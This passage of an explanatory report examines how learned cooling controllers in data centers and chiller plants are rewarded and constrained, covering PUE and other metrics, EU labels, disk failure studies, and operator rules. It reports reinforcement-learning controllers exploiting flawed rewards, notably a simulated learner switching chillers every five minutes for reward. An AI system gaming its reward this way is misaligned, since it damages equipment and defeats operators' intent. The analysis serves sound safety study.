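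The 40 percent in the title is a reduction in cooling energy. Evans and Gao equate it with a 15 percent reduction in PUE overhead, which implies that cooling made up about three eighths of the overhead. They don't give the site's PUE. If it was 1.12, Google's fleet average in 2013, the system lowered it to about 1.10 and cut the facility's total energy use by only 1.6 percent, which is still a lot of electricity at Google's scale.

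The saving was measured in a real plant at one site. The published graph shows a typical day of testing, in which PUE dropped sharply when operators turned the recommendations on and jumped back when they turned them off. Weather is unlikely to explain such abrupt changes. But the announcement doesn't report water use, server-fan power or how long the trial lasted.

### Kilowatts per ton of cooling

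*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) used another ratio for the 2018 system, which sent its commands directly to the plant. The improvement from 12 to around 30 percent was in kilowatts per ton, the power the cooling system draws for each ton of cooling it delivers. This is a sensible way to judge a cooling plant because it leaves out the power equipment, which the controller can't affect, and adjusts for the amount of heat to remove.

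That adjustment is also the metric's weakness, because it counts every ton of cooling as output, needed or not. Suppose cooling accounts for 150 kW of the original overhead in the server-fan example. Removing 1,000 kW of heat takes about 285 tons of cooling, so the plant uses 0.53 kW per ton. After the change, it uses 120 kW to remove 1,050 kW of heat, or about 300 tons, which is 0.40 kW per ton. By this measure the cooling is 24 percent more efficient, but the facility's total power has risen by 1.7 percent.

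Kilowatts per ton can also understate savings. Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's operators, reported that the system learned to make colder water than normal in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. If the colder water also cooled the air, the server fans may have slowed down, and kilowatts per ton would miss that saving. Like PUE, the ratio also omits the water that the towers evaporate and the carbon intensity of the electricity.

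### Water

Evaporating water often uses less energy than other ways of cooling, so an operator can lower PUE by using more water. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. A facility that removed all its heat through cooling towers, using two gallons of water an hour per ton of cooling, would have a WUE of about 2.

Suppose a data center with 1,000 kW of computing can choose between evaporative cooling, with a PUE of 1.15 and a WUE of 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, and dry coolers, with a PUE of 1.30 and no water use. Over a year, the dry coolers save about 13,000 m³ of water and use 1.3 GWh more electricity, or 100 kWh per cubic meter of water saved. If the power stations evaporate 2 liters for each kilowatt-hour they generate, they lose a fifth of the water saved at the site. Whether the remaining water savings justify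 the extra electricity depends on how scarce water is near the site.

Published WUE values are hard to compare. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026) found that only thirteen of the twenty largest data-center operators report both PUE and WUE. Some operators count all the water they take in, while others count only what they don't return. The usual methods also treat recycled wastewater the same as drinking water. Amazon Web Services had the lowest WUE, followed by Meta, which did best on the two metrics together. Amazon Web Services paid for the study, although its authors state that they kept full control of the analysis.

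Cooling controls can sometimes save both energy and water. Meta cools most of its data centers with outdoor air, which passes through a mist when it is too hot or too dry. Since 2021, a reinforcement-learning controller trained in a simulator has set the airflow in one pilot region. Meta reports that supply-fan energy fell by 20 percent on average and water use by 4 percent. Both could fall because the system had supplied more air than the servers needed under the old rules.

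Supplying too little air could make the servers' own fans work harder. Meta's engineers wanted to limit the temperature rise in the cold aisles or keep cold-aisle pressure above hot-aisle pressure. Either should reduce this risk. They report that temperatures stayed within specification but give no figure for server-fan energy.

### Carbon and reused heat

A facility can have a low PUE and still have high emissions. A facility with a PUE of 1.1 on a grid that emits 400 g/kWh causes 440 g of emissions per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, while one with a PUE of 1.4 on a 50 g/kWh grid causes 70 g. Emissions per kilowatt-hour of computing energy are called carbon usage effectiveness (CUE), which has a standard from ISO/IEC (2022).

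CUE and WUE share PUE's server-fan problem because they have the same denominator. At 400 g/kWh, the warmer air in the example raises emissions from 480 to 488 kg an hour, but CUE improves from 480 to 465 g/kWh. An operator could therefore report improvements in all three metrics while using more electricity and causing more emissions.

PUE also does not account for heat that a data center supplies to its neighbors, and supplying that heat can make PUE worse. Waste heat is often too cool for a district-heating network. If the operator of the original 1,200 kW facility installs a 100 kW heat pump to warm it and counts the pump as overhead, PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.30. A separate metric, the energy reuse factor, measures the share of energy that is reused. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), a draft from March, subtracts the energy used to upgrade reused heat from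 the facility's total.

### Idle servers

PUE counts a kilowatt-hour that an idle server wastes the same as one used for computing that someone needs. PUE can even get worse when an operator stops the waste, because part of the overhead is fixed. Gao found that PUE fell steeply as the load on Google's servers rose from zero to about 70 percent of the maximum, and then leveled off.

Suppose a facility's overhead is a fixed 80 kW plus 12 percent of its computing load. At a computing load of 1,000 kW, the overhead is 200 kW and PUE is 1.20. If the operator switches off idle servers that draw 200 kW, the overhead falls to 176 kW and total power falls from 1,200 to 976 kW. The facility does the same work with 19 percent less power, but its PUE rises to 1.22. More efficient servers would have a similar effect.

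A cooling controller doesn't usually decide which servers run, so this flaw matters less for the controller's reward than for the company that sets its targets. A manager whose bonus depends on PUE has a reason to leave idle machines on.

### Where the meter sits

Electricity loses some energy on its way to the servers. It typically passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries bridge power cuts, and then through distribution units that feed the racks. Rittech's *ISO/IEC 30134-2:2018* lists a category of PUE for each possible meter point. The facility draws 1,200 kW in every row of the next table.

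| Category | Where the meter measures computing energy | Reading (kW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE1 | Output of the uninterruptible power supply | 1,045 | 1.15 |
| PUE2 | Output of the distribution units | 1,020 | 1.18 |
| PUE3 | Input of the computing equipment | 1,000 | 1.20 |

Metering further upstream counts cable and distribution losses as computing energy instead of overhead, which makes PUE look better. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of a later European draft, reports a move from meters at the distribution units to meters at the racks and expects PUE values to improve, but by the formula they should get slightly worse. Even the strictest category counts server fans as computing, because the meter sits outside the server.

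Metering errors can also distort the total. Google began including natural gas in its PUE in 2011, and some sites then misread their gas meters because the meters used different units. Staff noticed when the actual PUE was 0.02 to 0.1 higher than the neural network's prediction.

### The case for PUE

PUE is easy to calculate, and almost every operator already has the data. Donnellan and colleagues recommend it for following one site over time or spotting trends in large samples, but warn against using it to compare a few facilities. They state that PUE does not cover trade-offs with water use, temperature setpoints and the efficiency of computing equipment. ISO/IEC (2026) sets no targets for PUE in the second edition of the standard and calls for a suite of metrics.

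The metric has also been useful. Donnellan and colleagues write that after 2007 operators discovered how inefficient they were and made many easy improvements. One was warmer supply air, which may have exaggerated the fall in PUE by increasing the power used by server fans, but this can't explain much of the fall. If server fans had doubled from 5 to 10 percent of the original computing load while the overhead stayed the same, PUE would have fallen only from 2.50 to 2.43. The average in 2014 was 1.65.

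This defense works well for PUE as a figure that people read, but less well for PUE as a reward. The server-fan case involves one site over time, which is the comparison PUE is supposed to be good for. An engineer who sees PUE improve while the electricity bill rises can look for the cause. A learner whose reward is PUE is not penalized for that outcome, and it may find it sooner than a person would because it tries far more combinations of setpoints.

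### Labels and minimum standards in Europe

The European Union is giving PUE more weight. On September 21, 2026, the European Commission adopted a scheme that grades data centers from A to G on PUE and WUE, like the energy labels on refrigerators. According to Linklaters, it covers sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, and the first labels are due by August 15, 2027. Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reports that the European Parliament and Council had two months to respond.

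The March draft set these limits, and Linklaters found them unchanged in July:

| Class | PUE | WUE (L/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 1.15 | Up to 0.1 |
| B | Up to 1.25 | Up to 0.2 |
| C | Up to 1.35 | Up to 0.4 |
| D | Up to 1.5 | Up to 0.6 |
| E | Up to 1.7 | Up to 0.8 |
| F | Up to 1.9 | Up to 1.0 |
| G | Above 1.9 | Above 1.0 |

The survey average PUE of 1.52 would earn an E. In the water example, evaporative cooling would get an A for energy and a G for water, while dry coolers would get a C for energy and an A for water. Publishing both grades is clearly better than publishing PUE alone because it shows the trade-off. The draft also requires each label to come with a document explaining how PUE and WUE depend on each other and on local conditions.

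Technology companies object that this is not enough. In *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, a press release from the trade association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) complains that data centers in Finland and southern Spain face the same scale. Peters also warns that operators may use more energy to improve their water grade, which is right, as the dry coolers show. The common scale is unfair if the label is meant to judge how well someone runs a site in Spain, but reasonable if it is meant to help a customer decide where to put new servers.

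Neither grade covers useful work. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticized the March draft for leaving out the efficiency of the computing equipment. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and may then add indicators of equipment efficiency.

Fixed classes also give operators a reason to aim for the next boundary. If the operator in the server-fan example kept warming the air until the fans used 150 kW and the overhead was 165 kW, PUE would be exactly 1.15. The site would move from a B to an A while its total power rose from 1,200 to 1,265 kW.

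The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) announces plans for a legislative proposal on minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, with a public consultation open until December 14, 2026. If those standards include a PUE limit, operators will have a stronger reason to make PUE an objective for their cooling controllers. They could avoid the server-fan problem by having the controller minimize the facility's total power and reporting PUE separately.

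## Warmer data centers: hardware failures and hot spots

A controller that minimizes a data center's total power accounts for the server fans but not for disks that fail early or processors that slow down in the heat. Operators usually deal with these problems by limiting the air temperature. How well a limit works depends on where the sensors are, how strictly the controller must follow it, and how much heat harms the hardware.

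### What warmer air saves and what it risks

Warmer supply air saves energy because the chillers can make warmer water and outdoor air can replace them on more days. Supplying less air saves fan power, which rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so 5 percent less air takes about 14 percent less power. *Temperature Management in Data Centers* (El-Sayed, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2012) cites estimates that each extra degree saves 2 to 5 percent of the energy, and mentions a Microsoft site in Silicon Valley that saved \$250,000 a year by raising the temperature two to four degrees.

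Heat can also raise costs because hot chips leak more current, so they use more power for the same work, and the server fans speed up. A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed, which engineers call throttling. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a mild form of this when Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 16,000 graphics processors. Throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the chips' voltage and clock speed. Rewarding a controller for saving total power would also reward such a slowdown, because slower chips use less electricity.

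Warm air also leaves operators less time to react when the cooling fails. Suppose the air in a server hall warms by 2 K a minute once cooling stops. Starting from 22°C, it reaches 32°C in five minutes, but starting from 27°C it takes two and a half. A large chiller can need several minutes to restart after a power cut, so the starting temperature may determine whether the servers shut down. Cooling failures are rare, so a reward based on everyday operation barely reflects this risk.

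### ASHRAE's ranges for servers

ASHRAE publishes temperature ranges for the air that enters the servers. Operators should normally stay in the recommended range, while the allowable range covers what the equipment can tolerate for shorter periods. The fifth edition of the guidelines, from 2021, gives these values:

| Class | Recommended | Allowable |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 18 to 27°C | 15 to 32°C |
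| A2 | 18 to 27°C | 10 to 35°C |
| A3 | 18 to 27°C | 5 to 40°C |
| A4 | 18 to 27°C | 5 to 45°C |
| H1 (dense air-cooled equipment, including AI servers) | 18 to 22°C | Up to 25°C |

A limit of 27°C is therefore cautious for ordinary servers but 2 K too high for an H1 rack in the same hall.

For liquid cooling, the guidelines classify a building's water supply by its highest temperature: 17, 27, 32, 40 or 45°C, with an open-ended class above that. The water can be warm because liquid carries heat away from the chips much better than air does. Most liquid-cooled servers also have some parts that need cool air, so the air limit still matters.

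The recommended range also caps relative humidity at 70 percent, or 50 percent where the air contains a lot of corrosive gas.

### What the disk records show

El-Sayed and colleagues studied latent sector errors, in which part of a disk becomes unreadable, using records of nearly 73,000 disks in seven Google data centers from January 2007 to May 2009. Errors clearly rose with temperature in only five of ten combinations of disk model and data center. Below 50°C, a straight line fitted the increase at least as well as an exponential curve. Engineers have often assumed instead that hardware failures rise exponentially with temperature, doubling with every 10 to 15°C.

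Those temperatures come from sensors inside the disks, which run warmer than the air around them. Each additional degree raised the error rate by at most about a tenth of its average. In one data center, 0.76 percent of the disks of one model developed errors in an average month, and each degree added 0.036 percentage points. A ten-degree increase would raise the monthly rate to 1.12 percent, an increase of almost half. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest extra protection against data loss if temperatures rise by ten degrees or more.

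Temperature swings had a more consistent effect than average temperature. Disks whose temperature varied more during a month had more errors in all ten combinations. The study measures variation as the standard deviation divided by the average in degrees Celsius, which makes cool disks look less stable than they are. A standard deviation of 2 K gives 0.08 for a disk that averages 25°C but 0.04 for one that averages 50°C.

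Sriram Sankar and colleagues at Microsoft reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Datacenter Scale Evaluation of the Impact of Temperature on Hard Disk Drive Failures* (2013). They studied tens of thousands of disks behind one online service and found that failures rose with average temperature but hardly depended on its variation. The two results may be compatible, because the Microsoft study counted failed disks instead of sector errors and had little chance of detecting an effect of variation at a site where temperatures varied little.

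A later Microsoft study suggests that both groups had left out a more important factor, humidity. *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-cooled Datacenters* (Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues, 2016) compared nine large data centers, some of them cooled with outdoor air. According to Silverton Consulting's *Surprises in disk reliability from Microsoft's free cooled datacenters* (2016), the records covered more than a million disks over 1.5 to 4 years. Datacenter Dynamics' *Humidity hits disk drives harder than temperature variations* reports that disks made up 89 percent of component failures and that problems with their controllers and adapters increased with humidity. In a passage that IBTimes UK quotes, the researchers conclude that high relative humidity damages reliability far more than temperature or its variation does.

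El-Sayed and colleagues had no humidity data, but humidity might partly explain their finding that the same disk model could have more than twice the error rate in one data center as in another. Temperature swings and humidity tend to occur together where outdoor air cools the servers, so the effect of one may have been attributed to the other. None of these studies assigned disks to conditions at random, and the 2016 study's much larger sample doesn't solve that problem, because it covers only nine sites.

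The humidity finding matters for controllers that cool air by evaporating water. If outdoor air arrives at 35°C and 25 percent relative humidity, misting it down to 25°C raises the relative humidity to about 64 percent, and cooling it to 22°C raises it to about 84 percent. A designer who tries to protect the disks by penalizing only temperature might therefore make their conditions worse. The Microsoft researchers still favored free cooling, concluding that software can hide the extra failures from users and that the savings far outweigh the cost of replacing the hardware.

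Most of this evidence is more than ten years old and concerns hard disks. Newer records from AI hardware show how disruptive failures are, but not how much heat contributes to them. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and traced about 59 percent of them to problems with graphics processors. Its report doesn't break the interruptions down by temperature.

### One hot rack among ten

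The studies relate failures to each disk's temperature or to conditions at the site, while a controller usually has readings from only a few air sensors. The air can be much hotter at one rack than at the next. Servers pull in air with their own fans, and if the cooling system supplies less cool air than the fans draw, the servers also take in hot exhaust air.

Suppose ten racks draw equal amounts of air and heat it by 12 K. The supply air is at 24°C, and the controller cuts the supply flow to 95 percent of what the racks draw. If the entire shortfall affects the last rack in the row, that rack draws half its air from the hot aisle.

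| Air supply | Nine racks | End rack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for all racks | 24.0°C | 24.0°C | 24.0°C |
| 5 percent short, spread evenly | 24.6°C | 24.6°C | 24.6°C |
| 5 percent short, all at the end rack | 24.0°C | 30.3°C | 24.6°C |

None of these cases violates a limit of 27°C on the average. The controller could even raise the supply temperature by another 2.4 K to save chiller power. The average would then be exactly 27°C, but the end rack would be at 32.7°C, above the allowable maximum for class A1. Its fans would speed up and draw in still more exhaust air.

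Limiting the highest reading is better than limiting the average, but only if a sensor is at the hot spot. Three sensors on randomly chosen racks would miss the end rack 70 percent of the time. Engineers can also remove the cause by closing the gap at the end of the row. Cooling the whole hall by 3.3 K would also bring the rack back to 27°C, but it would waste energy on the other nine.

### Meta's fixed envelope

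Hot spots are the main risk for Meta's airflow controller because it can't change the supply air temperature. Conventional control loops keep that air between 18 and 30°C and between 13 and 80 percent relative humidity. Both upper limits are above ASHRAE's recommended ranges. The temperature limit is 3 K above, but still within the allowable range for A1 servers.

This arrangement keeps the envelope out of the reward, so the controller can't leave the envelope to save energy. But keeping the supply air within the envelope doesn't guarantee the temperature at each rack, so Meta's training simulator also predicts cold-aisle temperature and pressure. The software started from real past conditions, tried different airflow settings, kept those with the best reward and trained the policy on them.

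The 20 percent saving in supply-fan energy corresponds to roughly 7 percent less air, if fan power follows the cube rule. In a case like the ten-rack example, a cut of that size could create a serious hot spot unless the old rules had supplied too much air. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification, based on measurements of both the average and the maximum cold-aisle temperature. Including the maximum makes this evidence much more convincing than an average alone, although it covers only the places with sensors.

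### A learner that has to overheat the hall to learn

Many researchers put the temperature limit into the reward instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, tested this approach in 2022 on simulated data centers. Their learner set the temperature and flow of the supply air every 15 minutes. With the settings they used for most tests, the reward was

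$$r = e^{-0.5\,(T-21)^2} - 10^{-5}P - 0.1\,v$$

where $T$ is the air temperature in the hall, $P$ is the facility's total power and $v$ is the number of degrees by which $T$ lies outside 19.5 to 22.5°C. The size of the published rewards suggests that $P$ is in watts. If so, each degree outside the range costs as much as 10 kW, in a facility that uses about 110 kW. The first term adds a bonus worth up to 100 kW for staying at 21°C.

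These are large penalties, but they didn't protect the hall during training, because the learner had to overheat it to learn that overheating was penalized. The hall's limit was 32°C, ASHRAE's allowable maximum for A1 servers. In the first 50 days, some versions of the learner exceeded it more than 1,000 times, in some cases by more than 15 K.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a correction step. Before the simulator carries out a command, a heat-balance model predicts the hall temperature at the end of the next period. If the prediction exceeds 32°C, software replaces the command with the nearest one that should keep the temperature below the limit. The model's one unknown constant can be estimated from the records of an ordinary, safe controller. A neural network trained on the same records predicted overheating poorly because they contained no examples of it.

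They tested the correction with a load pattern recorded from 4,000 servers. One version assumed that the load stays constant for 15 minutes, and another assumed the steepest rise in the records.

| Controller | Average power (kW) | Violations of the 32°C limit | A quarter of violations exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.7 | Not given | Not given |
| Penalty only | 79.5 | 3,446 | 7.1 K |
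| Correction, constant load | 81.3 | 42 | 1.3 K |
| Correction, steepest rise | 82.2 | 18 | 0.7 K |

The stricter correction eliminated more than 99 percent of the violations and kept 91 percent of the power saving. Eighteen violations remained because the temperature prediction is approximate. Wang and colleagues suggest a standby cooling unit as a final safeguard.

In tests with a simpler load pattern, the learner chose colder supply air and less of it, rather than running the servers warmer. This slowed the server fans and cut server power by more than 20 percent. The result is a counterexample to the rule that warmer data centers use less energy, and it depends on the reward including total power. But the fans must have used over a fifth of the servers' power in the simulation, so a facility with more efficient fans would save less.

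The model also assumes that the air in the hall is perfectly mixed, so it cannot represent hot spots. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) instead simulated the airflow around 299 servers, with nine temperature sensors in the cold aisle and nine in the hot aisle. The limit was now a temperature difference of 20 K between the two aisles. A learner rewarded only for saving energy used 15.2 percent less power than a PID controller but often broke the limit during training. The correction reduced the saving to about 14 percent and almost always kept the difference within 20 K. Panels in the simulated hall already kept hot exhaust out of the cold aisle, so the correction may reduce the saving by a different amount in other halls.

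### A penalty scaled by 0.005

Two simulation studies from 2026 use a temperature band of 20 to 26°C for a small data center with two zones. The band lies inside ASHRAE's recommended range for ordinary servers, but its top is 1 K above the allowable maximum for H1 equipment. In November, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, gave the reward as

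$$r = -\,\omega\,\frac{E}{E_{\max}} - 0.005\,(1-\omega)\,\frac{v}{T_{\max}}, \qquad \omega = 0.5$$

$E$ is the cooling system's power, and $v$ is the number of degrees outside the band, added up over both zones. $E_{\max}$ and $T_{\max}$ are scaling constants.

The weights look equal, but the factor of 0.005 makes the temperature term tiny. Saving 1 percent of maximum power adds $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ to the reward. A violation of $v$ degrees subtracts $0.0025\,v/T_{\max}$. The two cancel when

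$$v = 2\,T_{\max}.$$

This formula penalizes overheating far too lightly. The paper doesn't specify $T_{\max}$, but if it is 1 K, a 1 percent saving offsets 2 K of overheating, or 1 K in each zone. A 10 percent saving offsets 10 K in each zone, which would put both at 36°C. If $T_{\max}$ is 10 K, even a 1 percent saving offsets 10 K in each zone.

The simulated controller doesn't seem to have exploited this. Yang and colleagues report that it saved the most energy and had the smallest temperature violations of all the methods they compared. It could choose only from a fixed list of setpoints, which probably prevented the problem by limiting how warm the zones could get. If so, the list protected the servers, and a designer who copied the reward into a system with a wider range of setpoints would lose that protection. Alternatively, the software may have used a different scale from the printed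 formula.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, used the same band and the same factor of 0.005 in August, with weather from Stockholm and Arizona. The deduction is a weak, soft penalty, although they call it a "hard penalty".

Neither reward discourages temperature swings inside the band, and the comfort bands for people do not either. In the November paper, the reward for an office building penalizes frequent changes in fan speed, partly to reduce wear. The data-center reward has no such penalty, although the Google disk records suggest that temperature swings may matter there.

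### Failure rates under learned control

These simulations measure how many degrees temperatures go outside a band, which can't show how many disks or processors a controller destroys. Operators of real data centers could find out from their repair records, but Meta's account of the airflow controller gives no hardware failure rates, and neither do Google's announcements of its 2016 and 2018 systems.

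A short pilot couldn't reliably detect a small rise in disk failures. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, data centers typically replace 1 to 5 percent of their disks each year. Suppose the rate is 3 percent under the old controller and 3.3 percent under a learned one. A hall with 1,000 disks would then have 33 failures a year instead of 30, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, an operator would need to follow about 53,000 disks under each controller for a year. Microsoft's study covered more than a million disks, so the largest operators have enough hardware to make the comparison.

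## Chiller plants: equipment wear and operators' rules as constraints

A chiller plant may have only three compressors, each built to run for many years. That is too few to compare failure rates, as an operator with a million disks can, and a trial of a few months is too short to show whether a controller shortens the compressors' lives. Operators protect these machines with rules about how to run them, and a learned controller can follow only the rules that someone has written down for it. Luo and colleagues describe in detail the work of writing down such rules for a controller whose reward measured only energy use.

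### Two sites on alternating days

The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy than Trane's rules at a university, where the plant cooled several buildings, and 13 percent less at a single complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The two controllers alternated for three months at each site. The learned one had to respect 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on later sensor readings.

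The savings were larger when the weather was cool and the load was low. On hot days with a high load, the machines run close to their maximum, which leaves a controller few choices. Both trials took place between seasons. The published results for one of them run from July 19 to November 1, 2021, and the cumulative saving grew over that period. The team suggests that more training data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather may explain the increase. If the weather explains much of it, a plant with a long, hot summer would save less over a full year.

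### From 10 million commands to one

With just four values each, the twelve adjustable settings allow about 10 million combinations. The software builds candidates one setting at a time and drops any that break an action constraint, which leaves about 100,000. Most of these are close to the previous command, and a few are further away.

Ten neural networks then evaluate every candidate. They have the same design but were trained from different random starting weights, with the data in a different order. Each predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 limited readings will reach. The controller computes the mean and standard deviation of the ten predictions. The standard deviation is large where the predictions differ widely. The controller discards a candidate if the mean plus one standard deviation breaks a limit. Among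 the rest, it usually picks the one with the lowest mean predicted power plus one standard deviation.

Here is an invented example with three candidates and an upper limit of 45°F on the water temperature:

| Candidate | Highest temperature (°F) | Mean plus one deviation | Power (kW) | Mean plus one deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 45.3 | 480 ± 10 | 490 |
| B | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 44.5 | 490 ± 30 | 520 |
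| C | 43.9 ± 0.2 | 44.1 | 500 ± 10 | **510** |

The controller discards command A and sends command C, even though command B has a lower mean power. In 5 percent of steps, or about 14 times a day, it explores instead. In those steps it reduces each command's predicted power by the deviation, which favors B, and picks a command at random, with better-scoring commands more likely to be picked. The team retrained the networks every day, so a command that turned out badly could change the next day's choices.

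One standard deviation is a small margin. Even if the spread of the networks' predictions matched their true error and the errors were normally distributed, a command that only just kept this margin would break the limit about one time in six. The predictions can also be close together and all wrong, since the networks are trained on the same data.

### Limits without prices

A soft penalty might have suited the managers, who accepted small violations of the limits on sensor readings, but the team found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. With 24 limits, somebody would have had to say how many kilowatt-hours a degree of water temperature or a unit of pressure is worth. It was also impossible to guarantee that readings would stay within the limits, because future readings depend on the weather and the load. The filter is a compromise that respects every limit as long as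 the predictions are right.

It was also difficult to obtain the limits themselves. A facility manager could look at a situation and say whether it was acceptable, but couldn't list in advance every rule behind that judgment. Some of the rules were complicated once somebody had written them out. One had this form:

$$T \le \min(C,\; S + 3), \qquad S = \max\left(B,\; \min\left(A,\; A - (A - B)\,\frac{x - a}{b - a}\right)\right)$$

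Here $T$ is a measured temperature and $S$ is its target. The other symbols are either readings or values that the managers chose and could change. The formula looks like a schedule that requires colder water in hotter weather. Suppose $x$ is the outdoor temperature, and the target falls from $A = 48$°F when it is $a = 60$°F outside to $B = 42$°F when it is $b = 90$°F. At 75°F outdoors, the target is 45°F and the limit is 3°F above that, or 48°F. The term $C$ caps the limit however cool the day is.

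### Rules that left no permitted command

During some control steps, the filters removed every candidate. Control then went back to Trane's rules, and the engineers had to work out which constraints were in conflict. Rules that are sensible individually can conflict when combined. Suppose two chillers are running. One rule requires a condenser pump for each chiller, another requires at least 1,500 gallons per minute from each pump, and a third, written for a single chiller, caps the total at 2,800 gallons per minute. Two pumps need at least 3,000, so no command can satisfy all three rules.

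Other rules were too strict but not contradictory. The team compared the two controllers' decisions and found several occasions when Trane's rule-based controller had sent a command that the learned controller would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. Trane and the team then relaxed those constraints. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers broke them.

An engineer could find many of these mistakes before a trial by checking a year of the old controller's commands and readings against the new constraints. Any rule that rejects a large share of these records is either too strict or requires something the plant has never done.

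This check can't find a missing rule, and neither could the methods the team used during the trials. Engineers soon notice an overly strict rule because it leaves the controller without a command or reduces its savings. A missing rule produces no error message and may even let the controller save more energy. Luo and colleagues describe several constraints that they relaxed but none that they added after a surprise. Perhaps there were no surprises, but a process that mostly reveals overly strict rules will tend to loosen the constraints over time.

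### What a start does to a chiller

Operators worry particularly about short cycling, starting and stopping a machine at short intervals. According to Trane's (2026) manual for its centrifugal chillers, the software checks before each start that water is flowing and that oil pressure has held for 60 seconds. After a stop, the oil pump runs for another three minutes while the compressor coasts. The software also enforces a minimum time between starts, which technicians can set from 5 to 60 minutes. If a chiller keeps tripping on its backup protections, the repeated changes in heat and pressure can wear out seals, sensors and motors early.

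*Motor Protection*, a bulletin on chiller controls, explains that successive starts also heat the motor and its starter. For another line of chillers, Trane's *Compressor Starts per Hour RTAC* describes a five-minute timer that in practice allows 10 or 11 starts an hour. One type of starter should be limited to four starts an hour because its resistors need time to cool.

These timers prevent immediate damage but still allow far more starts than a careful operator would want. At ten starts an hour, a compressor could start 240 times a day. The managers in the DeepMind trials did not let chillers turn on and off more than once every two hours, which allows at most 12 starts a day.

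Too little use can also harm a compressor. Trane's *Scroll Compressor Wear Calculation CGAM* warns that if one compressor in a group never runs, its internal parts get less lubrication. To spread the work, the chiller's software gives each compressor a wear score equal to its number of starts plus its hours of operation. A compressor with ten starts and ten hours scores 20, the same as one with two starts and eighteen hours. The formula is crude, but a reward based only on energy includes neither starts nor hours.

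Such a reward can also encourage switching. In the trial data, one chiller used less power than two at a load of about 200 tons but more at 800 tons, so the two options use the same power at some load in between. If the load hovers around that point, a controller rewarded only for saving energy can gain a little by switching a chiller every few minutes, ignoring the energy needed to start it.

A controller that sets only temperatures may still cause a chiller to shut down. According to Trane, a chiller shuts down when its water is colder than the setpoint by more than a preset amount. If a controller raises the setpoint from 42 to 47°F in one step, the water is then 5°F too cold, and the chiller may shut down. The DeepMind controller limited how far each setting could move in one step, which reduces this risk.

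### Decisions the learner didn't make

Because of the two-hour rule, the controller has to predict whether two chillers can meet the load for the next two hours before it turns off a third. Its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used engineers' advice and past data to write rules by hand for the number of chillers to run, and let the learned part choose the remaining settings. The plant also had to balance the chillers' running hours over several weeks. That depends on the order in which they start, so the team left that order out of the controller's commands.

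The design therefore protected the compressors by taking decisions away from the learner. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Dutta and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind simulation study, shows what can happen when the learner keeps those decisions. Its learners controlled two chillers for 12 hours at a time. The reward included up to 30 points per five-minute step for equal running hours, while the power term was worth at most 4.

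The balance term is zero until both chillers have run. A learner that ran one chiller for four hours before changing over, as an operator would like, therefore gave up as many as 30 points in each of 48 steps, or up to 1,440 points. It could earn at most 576 points for low power over the whole 12 hours. One learner therefore switched chillers on and off every five minutes. It earned more reward than the controller the team preferred, but this switching would damage real chillers.

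The team also tried penalizing frequent switching, but the learners had trouble learning anything useful with the penalty. A two-level controller worked better. Its upper level chose which chillers to run, then handed control of the temperatures to the lower level for between five minutes and four hours. The two-level controller used 10 percent less energy than the rapid switcher and 17 percent less than a simple set of rules with a fixed water temperature. Wong and colleagues had not tested it in a real plant.

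### The price of a start

Other designers penalize each start. *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets the penalty for starting an air compressor equal to the energy it would use in a minute at full power. For a 2 kW machine that is 120 kJ, or 0.033 kWh, which costs about half a cent at \$0.15 per kWh. If the machine draws 0.5 kW while idling, the learner should turn it off for any pause longer than four minutes. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) instead gives each air compressor an hourly switching allowance based on the manufacturer's limit, and penalizes only switching beyond that allowance. A learner may therefore use the whole allowance for a tiny energy saving.

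*Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* prices each compressor start at €0.0133 by dividing the €2,000 cost of a new compressor by its 150,000 rated starts, and adds a surcharge for starts less than an hour apart. One kelvin-hour of discomfort costs €1, as much as 75 ordinary starts. The study trained two learners for the simulated Brussels house with the same reward. SAC kept the heat pump running continuously, while proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common learning algorithm, started it 4.3 times a day in the coldest period. The price per start was evidently too small to determine how often the heat pump started.

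That may not matter much for this house. At 4.3 starts a day, the compressor would take 96 years to reach 150,000 starts. SAC's perfect record is also partly due to the study counting the heat pump as running at anything above 0.1 percent of its capacity, and SAC sometimes went almost that low. The paper mentions 10 to 20 percent as the minimum for a real variable-speed machine, so a real one might have had to switch off.

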